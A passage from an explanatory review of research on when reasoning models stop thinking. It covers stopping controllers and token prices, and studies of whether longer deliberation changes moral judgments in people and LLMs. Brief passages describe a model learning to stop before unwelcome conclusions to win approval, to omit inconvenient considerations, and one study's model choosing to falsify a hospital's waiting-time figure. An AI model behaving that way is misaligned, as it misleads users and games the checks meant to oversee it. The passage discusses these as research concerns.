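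Later methods mostly kept the length penalty but applied it more selectively. Penalising length even in wrong answers teaches a model to give up on hard problems, because when it can't solve a problem, it scores best by failing quickly. Han and colleagues therefore reward brevity only in correct answers, and they also show the model shortened versions of its own reasoning traces during training. They report that this cut the output of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 46.3 per cent on olympiad problems, with a 4.6 per cent gain in accuracy.

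Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, also reward brevity only among correct attempts. An attempt of length *L* earns a bonus proportional to

$$\frac{L_{\max}-L}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}},$$

where the maximum and minimum are the longest and shortest correct attempts at the same problem. Correct attempts of 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens earn 1, 0.75 and 0. But if the only correct attempts take 2,000 and 2,010 tokens, they earn 1 and 0, so ten extra tokens cost as much in the second case as 4,000 in the first. This rewards being briefer than the other attempts, but it doesn't compare the benefit of more reasoning with a fixed price, as the value of computation does.

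### A controller that puts a price on tokens

Training a model to be brief can change how it reasons as well as when it stops. A separate controller can shorten the reasoning without retraining the model. Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter controller that reads the partial trace at paragraph breaks and either lets the reasoning continue or adds a short instruction to be concise, skip unnecessary steps or finish. They report that it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 4.7 points across seven benchmarks while cutting its output by 53.3 per cent. With a 32-billion-parameter model that they had not used to train the controller, output fell by 45.6 per cent across four benchmarks, while accuracy fell only from 62.3 to 62.1 per cent.

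Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, built a controller around an explicit price. Its reward for stopping after step *i* is

$$r_i = A_i-\lambda L_i,$$

where *A* is the accuracy of the answer the model would give at that point, *L* is the number of tokens so far, and λ is the price of a token in units of accuracy. If λ is 0.00001, another 2,000 tokens cost 0.02, so they must add 2 percentage points of expected accuracy. At ten times that price they must add 20 points. The formula doesn't say what λ should be. The user sets it, and in doing so decides how much a right answer is worth.

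The best value available at step *i*, leaving aside the tokens already spent, is

$$V_i=\max\Big\{A_i,\ \mathbb{E}[V_{i+1}]-\lambda\,(L_{i+1}-L_i)\Big\}.$$

This is the same comparison the donor used to plan her two calculations. The model should stop when the first term, the value of answering now, is at least as large as the second, the value of continuing. Suppose an answer now has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and 2,000 more tokens would raise that to 73 per cent. After subtracting 2 points for the tokens, continuing is worth 71, so the model should continue. If the extra tokens would raise the chance only to 71 per cent, continuing is worth 69, so the model should stop.

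The controller has to learn to approximate this rule from examples. Ehab and colleagues trained it in three stages:

1. The reasoning model writes full traces for about 40,000 competition problems with known answers.
2. Software cuts each trace after every paragraph, forces a final answer and grades it.
3. Training adjusts a small network attached to the model's last layers. At the end of each paragraph, the network gives a probability of stopping, and training pushes these probabilities towards the highest average reward.

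If the penalty for continuing to reason was low from the start, the controller learned to almost never stop. So Ehab and colleagues started with a higher penalty and lowered it in stages.

For each model, the table gives their results at the setting with the best overall trade-off. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and AIME contains very hard competition problems. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI, and DRPO-7B is a version of the DeepSeek model that other researchers had already trained to be brief.

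| Model | Test | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Cut in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | GSM8K | 88.7 → 88.0 | 1,219 → 496 | 59% |
| | MATH-500 | 77.4 → 78.1 | 3,377 → 1,325 | 61% |
| | AIME | 48.0 → 47.1 | 9,873 → 9,190 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GSM8K | 93.4 → 92.7 | 278 → 223 | 20% |
| | MATH-500 | 92.3 → 89.4 | 1,126 → 728 | 35% |
| | AIME | 67.5 → 66.0 | 6,001 → 5,617 | 6% |
| DRPO-7B | GSM8K | 91.5 → 91.0 | 398 → 322 | 19% |
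| | MATH-500 | 85.6 → 85.7 | 1,096 → 807 | 26% |
| | AIME | 44.4 → 36.9 | 4,359 → 2,006 | 54% |

Ehab and colleagues report that the controller cut reasoning by roughly 20 to 60 per cent in most cases, with less than 2 per cent of accuracy lost, but the results in their table vary more than that. On AIME, the DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B needed nearly all their reasoning, so the controller saved little. DRPO-7B saved 2,353 tokens there but lost 7.5 points of accuracy, which is worthwhile only if saving 1,000 tokens matters more than losing about 3.2 points. For the DeepSeek model on MATH-500, the text reports a cut of 52.8 per cent and a gain of 2.7 points, which differ from the figures in the table.

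Stopping the trace doesn't always stop the reasoning. When Ehab and colleagues let the models write freely after an early stop, the two 7-billion-parameter models often kept reasoning in the answer. The researchers prevented this in the main tests by making the model begin with the final answer.

### When a confidence threshold is enough

Many earlier controllers estimate the chance that the current answer is right and stop once that chance passes a fixed level, such as 90 per cent. Ehab and colleagues prove that such a rule can do arbitrarily worse than the best possible rule, even if its estimates are perfect.

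A numerical version of their proof shows why. Suppose two kinds of trace are equally common, and in both an answer now has a 1 per cent chance of being right. In the first kind, another 2,000 tokens would guarantee a right answer. In the second, the model would write another 100,000 tokens and still get it wrong. With λ at 0.00001, continuing scores 0.98 in the first case and −1 in the second. The best rule continues in the first and stops in the second, averaging 0.495. A threshold rule has to treat both alike because the current chance of being right is the same, so it averages 0.01 if it always stops and −0.01 if it always continues.

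The best rule therefore does about 50 times as well as the threshold rule. If the current chance were 0.1 per cent, it would do about 490 times as well, and the ratio has no upper limit. But the ratio gets so large because the threshold rule's reward is close to zero, and the absolute difference in this example stays below 0.5. The difference was also much smaller in practice. On the DeepSeek model, OS-Pruner averaged 71.1 per cent accuracy with 3,671 tokens, while a threshold controller of the same design averaged 70.8 per cent with 4,272.

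A single threshold can even be the best rule. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) studied models that write a piece of code, receive a score for it and try to improve it, with the system keeping the best version so far. The score, from 0 to 1, reflects whether the code passes its tests and how much time and memory it uses. Hammar and colleagues prove that one threshold is optimal if the prospects of improvement depend only on the current score and the expected gain shrinks as the score rises. These conditions exclude the counterexample, in which two traces with the same chance of being right have very different prospects.

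The threshold is the score at which the expected gain from one more round equals its cost, as with the house seller's lowest acceptable price. If perfect code is worth $1 and a round costs 1 cent, the system should stop when it expects another round to raise the score by no more than 0.01. The threshold stays the same from round to round. The kept version never gets worse, so once another round isn't worthwhile, no later round will be.

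Hammar and colleagues ran three commercial models for ten rounds on each of 50 programming tasks to estimate how fast the gains shrink. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds. They then compared stopping rules on 50 other tasks, assigning four values to good code. In all 12 combinations of model and value, the threshold gave a better average result than stopping after a fixed number of rounds or using an earlier adaptive rule. The proof assumes the estimated curves are exact, which they can't be. The task also suits a threshold unusually well, because running the code reveals its score before the system decides whether to stop.

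### Learning to stop from agreement

Brown and colleagues trained the closing token without using correct answers as labels. They took 1,000 traces from Qwen3-4B and paused each at up to 40 points to prompt the model for a short answer. They call an answer stable if it matches every later answer, including the one at the end. In one trace about the angle of a pie chart slice, the model reached the correct answer of 107 degrees after 1,235 tokens, changed it to 106, and later returned to 107, so the answer was stable only from 1,573 tokens onwards.

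The Settle method makes the closing token more likely at stable points and less likely before them. A penalty keeps the model's other predictions close to what they were before training. Without it, the trained model almost never produced a usable answer, and its accuracy was 0.03 per cent.

On MATH-500, Settle cut the average length by 39.9 per cent, from 4,829 tokens to 2,904, while accuracy fell by 0.50 points to 94.73 per cent. The 4,096-token cap used more tokens and scored 7 points lower. On other tests, accuracy rose by 3.8 points for one set of olympiad problems but fell by 3.7 for Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems. Using fewer tokens didn't always save much time. When the computer handled 32 problems at once, the total time fell by only about 7 per cent.

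Brown and colleagues also tested whether the closing token's probability predicts which answers are correct and will stay correct. They compared pairs of partial traces of the same length, where only one trace in each pair had such an answer. In the original model, that trace had the higher closing probability 51 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After training, it did so 81 per cent of the time. This fits the work on SAGE, which found that the newest token's probability is a poor guide and the probability of the whole trace is a better one.

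A wrong answer that never changes also counts as stable. Brown and colleagues accept this because further reasoning would use tokens without correcting it. Basing the labels in their training data on known right answers instead of stability would have changed only 689 of 40,000. Stability was a good substitute for correctness in that data, which they could check because they had the right answers.

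### What could replace the answer key?

All these methods take their training signal from answers that a program can grade, or from agreement with a fuller run of the same model. The donor's choice between nets and hens is a question about value, with no agreed answer to serve as *A* in OS-Pruner's reward or *y* in De Sabbata and colleagues' formula. A developer training a model when to stop on such questions would need another signal, and the model would learn to do whatever that signal rewards.

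Stability is the easiest signal to transfer. Suppose a model favours nets after 500 tokens and at every check up to 5,000. Trained on Settle's labels, it would learn to stop at 500, whether its verdict came from a good argument or a habit from training. The signal rewards the model for reaching the same verdict sooner. Nobody could check, as Brown and colleagues did, how often that verdict is right.

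A developer could instead reward agreement among runs that meet the arguments in different orders. This would catch some verdicts that depend on which argument came first. But runs of one model share the same training, so ten of them are no more independent than the donor's ten friends who began with the same book. Rewarding agreement can also create it without any new argument. If seven runs in ten favour nets and training rewards the majority view, all ten may soon favour nets.

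Human ratings would bring in judgment from outside the model, but they would reward answers people like. Suppose approval replaces accuracy in OS-Pruner's formula, with λ at 0.00001. Using 2,000 tokens on an objection would then be justified only if it raised expected approval by at least 2 points. An objection that leads to an unwelcome conclusion would lower approval, so the model would learn to stop before reaching it. Asking the donor a year later whether she is glad of her choice would give her time to reconsider. But it would also reward reasoning that changes her values to fit the advice, much as Carlsmith's novel turns its readers into egoists.

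Raters could grade the reasoning instead of the verdict, for example by checking whether the model states the main objections fairly. The model would then learn to stop once it had covered everything the raters check for, and training would give it no reason to look for considerations they had missed.

The most promising stopping signal is probably whether more thought could still change the decision. The donor used this test when she stopped because every weight she took seriously favoured nets. A program can apply it once it has the weights and the estimates of what each charity achieves. But if the model also chooses the weights and is penalised for every token, it can finish sooner by leaving out the one weight that favours the campaign. Someone else therefore has to choose the weights, which requires a judgment about values.

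## Does more thinking change moral judgments?

Suppose the donor spends another weekend thinking about nets and hens. Her verdict might change from nets to the campaign. She might still buy nets but change her justification, from thinking that nets do the most good to thinking that she owes more to people than to animals. Her judgment might also improve, whether or not her verdict changes.

Researchers can directly observe whether more thinking changes a verdict. To learn whether it changes the justification, they mostly rely on the reasons that people or models report. Showing that a judgment has improved is hardest, because that requires a standard of correctness. Researchers can partly test for improvement by checking whether someone gives the same answer when an irrelevant detail changes, or finds good arguments more persuasive than bad ones, but someone who passes both tests can still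 be wrong.

### Moral dilemmas with a second task

Most experiments on people use dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Psychologists call approval of the push a utilitarian judgment because pushing him has the better consequences.

Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, tested the theory that utilitarian judgments depend on controlled thought, while refusals come from automatic emotional responses. According to Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, brain scans could show only that certain regions were active during such judgments, so the researchers interfered with the thinking. Participants read each dilemma as it appeared on a screen one character at a time,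 while digits scrolled past underneath. Some also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5, which added a cognitive load, meaning extra mental work that competes with the main task.

The load slowed only the utilitarian judgments, and it didn't make them noticeably rarer. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory, quotes the original prediction as slower utilitarian judgments "and/or" fewer of them. The prediction is easier to confirm because either result would have counted as a success.

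Other experiments did find that verdicts changed. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes studies in which people made fewer utilitarian choices while holding a pattern of dots in memory. In another study, people memorised a string of digits, and the researchers estimated separately how much each person cared about good outcomes and about avoiding harm. The memory task weakened the concern for outcomes. But *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* found no significant difference between 143 people who judged under cognitive load and 168 who didn't, so the effect on verdicts is still in dispute.

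Even if more thinking reliably changed moral judgments, that wouldn't show that it improved them. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* points out that people can reach a utilitarian answer by overriding an emotional response or by having a weaker one. One person may approve of the push after a struggle, and another because the man's death doesn't trouble him much. Researchers who treat the utilitarian answer as the thoughtful one still need a separate argument that it is right.

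### Deadlines and the people who miss them

*Time and Moral Judgment* (Suter and Hertwig, 2011) reports evidence that thinking longer can change people's moral verdicts. In one experiment, people had either seconds or minutes to answer. In another, they were told either to answer swiftly or to deliberate thoroughly. Faster answers were less often utilitarian, but only in dilemmas like the footbridge, where saving the group requires using an innocent person as a means.

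The time-pressure experiment in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* was much larger than its load experiment and found a slight difference in the opposite direction. The 543 people under time pressure gave utilitarian answers 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45.3 per cent for the 559 who had to wait, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Its margin of error is about 6 points even on cautious assumptions, so time pressure is unlikely to have cut utilitarian answers by more than about 3 points in that sample.

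Researchers who set a deadline have to decide what to do with late answers. Leaving them out can create a false effect, even though it seems natural because those people didn't answer under pressure. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and 80 per cent of them refuse to push the man, while only 40 per cent of slow deciders refuse. Suppose also that hurrying never changes anyone's answer. In a group with no deadline, 60 per cent refuse. In a group with a deadline, if all the slow deciders miss it and the researchers drop them, 80 per cent of those who remain refuse. The deadline appears to raise refusals by 20 percentage points, but the whole difference comes from dropping the slow deciders.

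Excluding participants who break a study's time rules can change its result considerably. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in a *Registered Replication Report*, combined results from 21 laboratories on whether people are more generous when they decide quickly. Participants chose how much money to put into a common pot, either within ten seconds or after a forced delay. About 66 per cent of those under time pressure missed the limit. When people who broke the time rules were excluded, those under pressure gave about 10 percentage points more than those who waited. When everyone was included, those under pressure gave 0.37 points less.

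The second figure is the fairer comparison because people were assigned to the groups at random. But it measures the effect of telling people to hurry, and most of them didn't manage to, so it doesn't show what would have happened if they had. The game also measured what people did with their money, which may differ from what they thought was right.

### Second thoughts

In *The Intuitive Greater Good*, Bago and De Neys (2019) had each participant judge the same dilemma twice, so they could compare each person's fast and slow answers. Participants first answered under a tight deadline while holding a pattern in memory, then answered again with as much time as they liked. Most of those whose final answer was utilitarian had already given that answer the first time. If utilitarian judgments generally came from correcting an emotional first reaction, most of these people should have rejected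 the utilitarian option at first.

This design is good at detecting changed verdicts because it records both answers from the same person. It may miss some changes, since people who have just given an answer may want to stick to it. It also can't show whether people spent the extra time testing their first answer or finding reasons to support it. *Dual processes and moral conflict* reports evidence that people who refuse to do harm are still intuitively sensitive to the greater good, so they don't seem to need long deliberation to notice the other side.

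Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, came closest to testing whether thinking improves judgment. Participants read about an adult brother and sister who choose to have sex, use contraception and come to no harm. They also read either a strong or a weak argument that this was acceptable. The strong argument was that our disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, which contraception had ruled out here. The weak argument was that the siblings would put more love in the world by having sex. Some participants judged the case immediately, and others first had two minutes to think.

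Only people given two minutes to think found the strong argument more persuasive than the weak one. The extra time made them more sensitive to the quality of the argument, which tells us more than a changed verdict would. But this interpretation depends on the researchers' view of which argument was better. Someone who thinks incest is wrong for reasons other than birth defects could say that the extra time made people more likely to be misled by the cleverer argument.

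### The same model with reasoning off and on

Unlike a person, a language model can answer the same dilemma afresh each time, because it keeps no memory of its earlier answers unless someone supplies them. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) used this to compare five models with their reasoning switched off and on. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode, giving a yes-or-no verdict and picking the ethical framework behind it from six labels, such as utilitarian or deontological. The scenarios included trolley problems, cases about loyalty and authority, and current disputes such as autonomous weapons and predictive policing. Madur compared the majority answers in the two modes.

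| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

The two models that reasoned most changed their verdicts most often, but GPT-5.5 changed more verdicts with 84 reasoning tokens than Gemini did with 532. The models differ in many other ways, so a comparison of five can't show whether longer reasoning causes more changes. Gemini's reasoning was also never fully off, because its lowest setting still allows a little.

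Every model changed its framework more often than its verdict, which suggests that reasoning changes justifications more than conclusions. The difference could also arise because models chose among six frameworks but only two verdicts, yes and no. Some answers changed even when a question was repeated in the same mode. Across the three tries, the verdict varied on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and the framework on 4 to 22, depending on the model and mode. Taking the majority of three answers reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, so an unknown share of the changes in the table would have happened without a change of mode.

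The label may also be a poor guide to the reasoning. Madur counted words associated with each framework in the reasoning the providers released. The dominant framework matched the label at least 90 per cent of the time for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, 58 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 24 per cent for Claude, though only 25 of Claude's 286 traces contained any of the words. The study's evidence about changes in justification is therefore mostly evidence that the label changed.

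Reasoning seemed to bring the models closer together on difficult cases. With reasoning off, the five models disagreed on 21 of the 100 scenarios. On those 21, the average number of pairs of models that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten with reasoning on. The models had been unanimous on the other 79 scenarios, but with reasoning on, exactly one model gave a different answer in four of them.

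Chance could explain some of this pattern. If a model's answers on close cases are partly random, the models will have disagreed on some scenarios only by chance. Asking again should produce more agreement on the scenarios where they disagreed and less on the rest, even if reasoning has no effect. A second run with reasoning still off would show how much of the change is due to chance. Madur also notes that the result would no longer be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons in the study. Agreement is also a weak sign of better judgment, since the models may make the same mistakes.

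A better test in the study used ten cases, each in three versions that changed details such as a person's race, nationality or occupation. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three cases with reasoning off and on one with reasoning on. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two to one, while Claude and Gemini stayed at one. This is a small improvement if those details shouldn't matter, but some versions varied age or criminal history, which can be relevant to a moral decision. On a similar test, with ten pairs of scenarios that differed only in wording, Claude and DeepSeek went from no inconsistent pairs to one when they reasoned.

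None of this shows whether a verdict was right. Madur wrote the scenarios, and no independent panel of ethicists checked them or supplied answers. Many of the scenarios are also textbook examples that probably appeared in the models' training data, so a model may repeat an answer from that data whether or not it reasons.

### Tokens requested and tokens used

Madur allowed Claude up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and it used 33 on average. Any study of whether more thinking helps has to account for this, because the experimenter controls only the limit, not how much reasoning the model does within it.

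For *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) made 12,350 calls to seven models through a service that routes requests to several providers. For four reasoning models, Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded how many the models actually used.

| Model | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
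| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

The requests failed in different ways. Claude stayed within its limit but usually finished well before reaching it, so raising the limit eightfold increased its reasoning by only 42 per cent. For GPT-5.1, the service converted each limit into an effort level, and all three positive limits led to the same amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 can't switch their reasoning off, and nothing enforced their limits. When the limit was 1,024 tokens, 79 per cent of DeepSeek's answers and 52 per cent of Qwen's exceeded it. A chart of results against the requested limits would therefore appear to cover a wide range of deliberation, even though most of the models hardly changed how long they thought.

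Kraishan therefore compared bias with the tokens each model had used. The questions were judgment calls for managers, not moral questions, and covered six known biases. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Each question had a plain version and one with the biasing detail added, and the model chose from a numbered scale of *n* options. The bias score was

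$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T-\mu_C}{n-1},$$

where μ_C is the average choice on the plain version and μ_T the average on the biased one. The sign *k* is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model moved in the direction people usually do. If an anchor moves the average choice on a seven-point scale from 3 to 4.2, the score is 1.2/6 = 0.2.

No model became reliably less biased as it used more tokens. The reasoning models were on average 0.031 more biased than their non-reasoning counterparts, but this difference was within the margin of error. Anchoring averaged 0.163 and was about as strong with the most reasoning as with none. Telling the models to restate every number in the question slightly reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, though with so few questions this could be chance.

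These results do bear on whether judgment improved, because the added details shouldn't affect the answer. The same kind of test could work for moral questions if people agreed on which details were irrelevant. But the study covers a narrow range of thinking lengths. GPT-5.1 never averaged more than about 225 tokens on a question, and no model averaged more than about 3,400. The study doesn't show what much longer reasoning would do, and its result for business decisions may not apply to moral ones.

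### Blaming patients more without treating them differently

A model can change its view of the facts of a moral case without changing what it would do. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models about two patients who need the same kidney. The patients are alike except that one has smoked, drunk heavily, used drugs or, in some versions, eaten badly. In an earlier study, 67.6 per cent of people gave the kidney to the patient without the bad habit. The models usually chose to decide at random.

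Seven of the models could answer with or without reasoning. With reasoning on, they rated the patient 0.36 points more responsible for the disease on a five-point scale, and 0.56 points more responsible for not getting the kidney. But they also chose at random more often, in 88.0 per cent of cases compared with 81.5 per cent without reasoning, so they were even less likely to act on those judgments.

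Most of the change in the decision came from two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the kidney to the patient without the bad habit 32.8 per cent of the time without reasoning and 1.7 per cent with it. GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from 58.9 to 46.1 per cent. Averaged over all seven models, these two drops amount to about 6.3 points, nearly the whole increase in random choices. The other five models rarely chose that patient, with or without reasoning.

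How Hosseini and colleagues presented the questions mattered more than whether the model reasoned. In their main experiment, each model answered a series of cases in one conversation. When they put each question in a new conversation, the share of random choices across all model versions fell from 83 to 64 per cent.

Hosseini and colleagues also read the reasons that five models gave. In 97 per cent of the answers where a model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random, it acknowledged that responsibility and then appealed to fairness. This helps explain the random choices, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning changed the justification, because the study had no comparable record of the models' reasons with reasoning off. The study also can't show whether the decisions improved. A model that moves away from what most people choose may be making a mistake or correcting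 one, and the researchers don't claim that people are right to favour the patient without the bad habit.

### Thinking before acting

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, compared what models do with what they judge to be right. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients waited an average of 38 minutes last quarter. If she records 29 minutes instead, the hospital gets a bonus that pays for three jobs, including her own. OLMo-3, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When it was put in Dana's place and told to reply with one letter, it chose the false figure in 20 of 32 tries.

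The experiment then gave the models up to 512 tokens to reason about what was at stake before acting. In a control condition, the models had the same token limit but restated the situation without judging it, so that any difference would come from the content of the reasoning and not its length. The table shows the change in the probability of the rule-breaking option for the two models that most clearly acted against their own judgment.

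| Model | Reasoning finished within 512 tokens | Change in probability of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 8% | −0.077 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 90% | −0.350 |

The limit cut OLMo-3 off in 92 per cent of its runs, so its result mostly describes decisions it was forced to make before it had finished reasoning. Cutting off the restatement in the same way made rule-breaking slightly more likely, so the interruption itself didn't cause the improvement. But the rest of the reasoning might have mattered, since the model's decision changed in four of 16 scenarios when it had 2,048 tokens. The table doesn't show whether reasoning helps Llama more or OLMo-3 just needed more tokens.

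About a third of the effect on OLMo-3 came from naming the rule at stake in one sentence, with no reasoning. What the model attends to may matter as much as how long it thinks, as with the instruction to restate the numbers in Kraishan's experiment.

In the study, the model's choices matched its stated judgment more closely when it reasoned before acting. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the model had also reasoned before giving that judgment, and letting it reason before acting made the two situations more alike. The greater consistency is an improvement only if the judgment was right.

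Reblitz-Richardson tested whether reasoning changes models' choices in 264 scenarios where following a written approval rule harms someone who isn't present. The model could follow the rule, break it openly to prevent the harm, or contact the person in charge, which would be too late to help. Reasoning made both models in the table less likely to prevent the harm. OLMo-3 shifted towards following the rule, and Llama-3.1 towards contacting the person in charge.

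The same happened with GPT-OSS-20B, although its figures are hard to compare with the others because they use a different measure. It broke the rule to protect the person in 54 per cent of cases without reasoning and in 25 per cent with it. The study's author personally answered ten of these scenarios and thought breaking the rule was right in nine. Judged by those answers, more thinking made the models' choices worse.

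## How do human and machine stopping compare?

People and reasoning models stop for different reasons, but they tend to think longest about the same problems. Andrea de Varda and colleagues reported this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), after timing people on a set of problems and counting the tokens that reasoning models wrote on the same ones. They counted tokens because a model's running time depends more on the hardware than on how much work it does on a problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

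Of the seven kinds of problem, arithmetic took the least effort from both people and models. ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, took the most. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the correlations between trace length and human response time for the model DeepSeek-R1. Among problems of the same kind, the correlation averaged 0.57, so trace length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in people's times. The correlation between the averages for each kind was 0.97, although that figure rests on only seven points.

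Nearly all of these problems have known answers. The closest test to the donor's question is *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which finds a similar pattern for content moderation dilemmas, where people must weigh values such as free expression against harm. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) finds the pattern in choices between possible explanations, even after adjusting for the extra time longer questions take to read. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) finds no general match on tasks with invented words.

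### Is the likeness more than a coincidence?

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*) argued that if trace length reflects useful effort, changing it should change how well the model does. They varied the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from no trace to its highest effort setting. Accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as many tokens to add single-digit numbers as to add double-digit numbers, although people take longer to add double-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suggested that models may have learned to write more on the kinds of problem that came with long demonstrations in training.

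In a letter of the same year, Hu objected on different grounds that the text of a trace may help the model produce its next words without showing the computation behind them. Some researchers have gone further, and one told Quanta Magazine (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2026) that much of a typical trace can be removed without harm. Dujmović pointed out that two systems can behave alike without working alike.

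De Varda and colleagues answered all three objections. In Hu and Wang's summary, they replied first that traces do grow with the difficulty of a sum in several ways, and that the long traces on trivial sums are a quirk of very easy items. Second, a trace's length can be informative even if the trace isn't faithful, since people's spoken accounts of their own thinking aren't fully faithful either. Third, they claimed only that people and models distribute effort similarly, which leaves open how each does it.

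Hu and Wang then tested two sizes of GPT-OSS at three effort settings. The length of the models' reasoning traces tracked the time people took about equally well at every setting, with an average correlation of 0.89 across kinds of problem. In arithmetic, the models used more tokens on the harder version of a sum in 47 of 48 comparisons, which makes it unlikely that they pad every answer equally.

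The stability of the match across effort settings tells us little, as Hu and Wang themselves say, because the setting hardly changed the length of the traces. They conclude that the setting works as an upper limit, while training has already fixed how the model spreads its tokens across problems. They also cite earlier work on student models trained to imitate the traces of a stronger model. The students' average match with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for their teachers. If models matched people just by copying long demonstrations, the students should have done at least as well as their teachers.

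People and machines probably do tend to think longest about the same problems, at least for puzzles. But they could still have very different stopping rules. One may drop a hard problem once it looks hopeless, while the other continues until something stops it.

### Long successes and long failures

In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data to look for this difference. The main test used 400 ARC puzzles, with 4,091 attempts by people and 1,637 by six open models.

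Simply comparing the length of successful and failed attempts would be misleading, because hard puzzles take longer and also produce more failures. Wang therefore compared attempts at the same puzzle, using the equation

$$\log t=\alpha+\beta c+\beta_M\,(c\times M)+\delta_{\text{agent}}+\gamma_{\text{puzzle}}+\varepsilon.$$

Here *t* is the length of the attempt, in seconds for people and tokens for models. *c* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *M* is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The δ term accounts for some agents being slower or wordier than others, the γ term accounts for some puzzles taking longer than others, and ε is the residual. β measures the relationship between success and length for people, and β_M measures how much that relationship differs for models.

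People's successful attempts lasted longer than their failed ones, whereas models produced longer traces when they failed. Wang estimates β_M at −0.66, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.81 to −0.50. Since *e*^(−0.66) is about 0.52, the ratio of the length of successful attempts to that of failed ones was about half as large for models as for people.

The figure of 0.66 may be somewhat too big. When Wang analysed the two groups separately, people's successes lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failures on the same puzzle, and the models' successes were about 21 per cent shorter. The direction is the same, but the difference is about 0.48. The joint equation uses one adjustment per puzzle for both groups, based mostly on data from people. Because trace length rises more steeply with difficulty than human time does, the equation probably attributes some of the models' extra work on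 hard puzzles to failure.

The data also can't show what makes a particular person stop. They don't identify individuals, so people who persist may just be better at puzzles. Each model tried each puzzle once, so the comparison is between different models, not between repeated tries by the same model.

On a second task, which tested intuitive reasoning, the estimate was in the same direction, at −0.41. The pattern was weaker on a relational task, where the solver combines stated relations and judges whether a conclusion follows. In separate analyses, people and models both took longer when they succeeded. The joint analysis still gave a difference of −0.97, but each model made only five to eight errors, and the sign of the models' result depended on how Wang adjusted for difficulty. This evidence is too weak to conclude that models in general persist when they are failing.

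### Can a long failure be rational?

A thinker has to decide whether to continue before she knows whether the attempt will succeed. Suppose every 1,000 tokens give a model a 20 per cent chance of solving a puzzle. A solution earns 100 points, 3 points are deducted for every 1,000 tokens used, and the limit is 10,000 tokens. Until the puzzle is solved, the expected gain from another 1,000 tokens is always 20 − 3 = 17 points, so the best policy is to continue until the model solves it or reaches the limit. This policy fails about 11 per cent of the time. Every failure uses 10,000 tokens, while the successes average about 3,800. A perfect stopping rule would therefore produce the same pattern Wang found in the models.

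A quick failure can be rational too, if the person correctly sees that she is making no progress. But some people in the study worked hard and still got it wrong. Among failed attempts, the median number of changes to the grid was 16 for the fastest quarter and 79 for the slowest.

If the chance of success had dropped to nearly nothing after 4,000 tokens, the other 6,000 would have been wasted, but the trace would have been just as long. Wang found that failed traces on the puzzles contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful ones of similar length. This suggests hesitation without progress, but doesn't prove it. *How AI agents search* found that search agents' correct answers also tended to come with shorter, less repetitive traces, but the differences were small and didn't appear for every agent.

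Wang proposes a better test: randomly assign the same model different budgets on the same puzzle and measure how often it succeeds at each one. The existing evidence is mixed. Vankov and colleagues changed the length of traces with little effect on accuracy, but Brown and colleagues' token cap made Qwen3-4B less accurate, so some of its long traces must have been leading to correct answers.

### One budget for many questions

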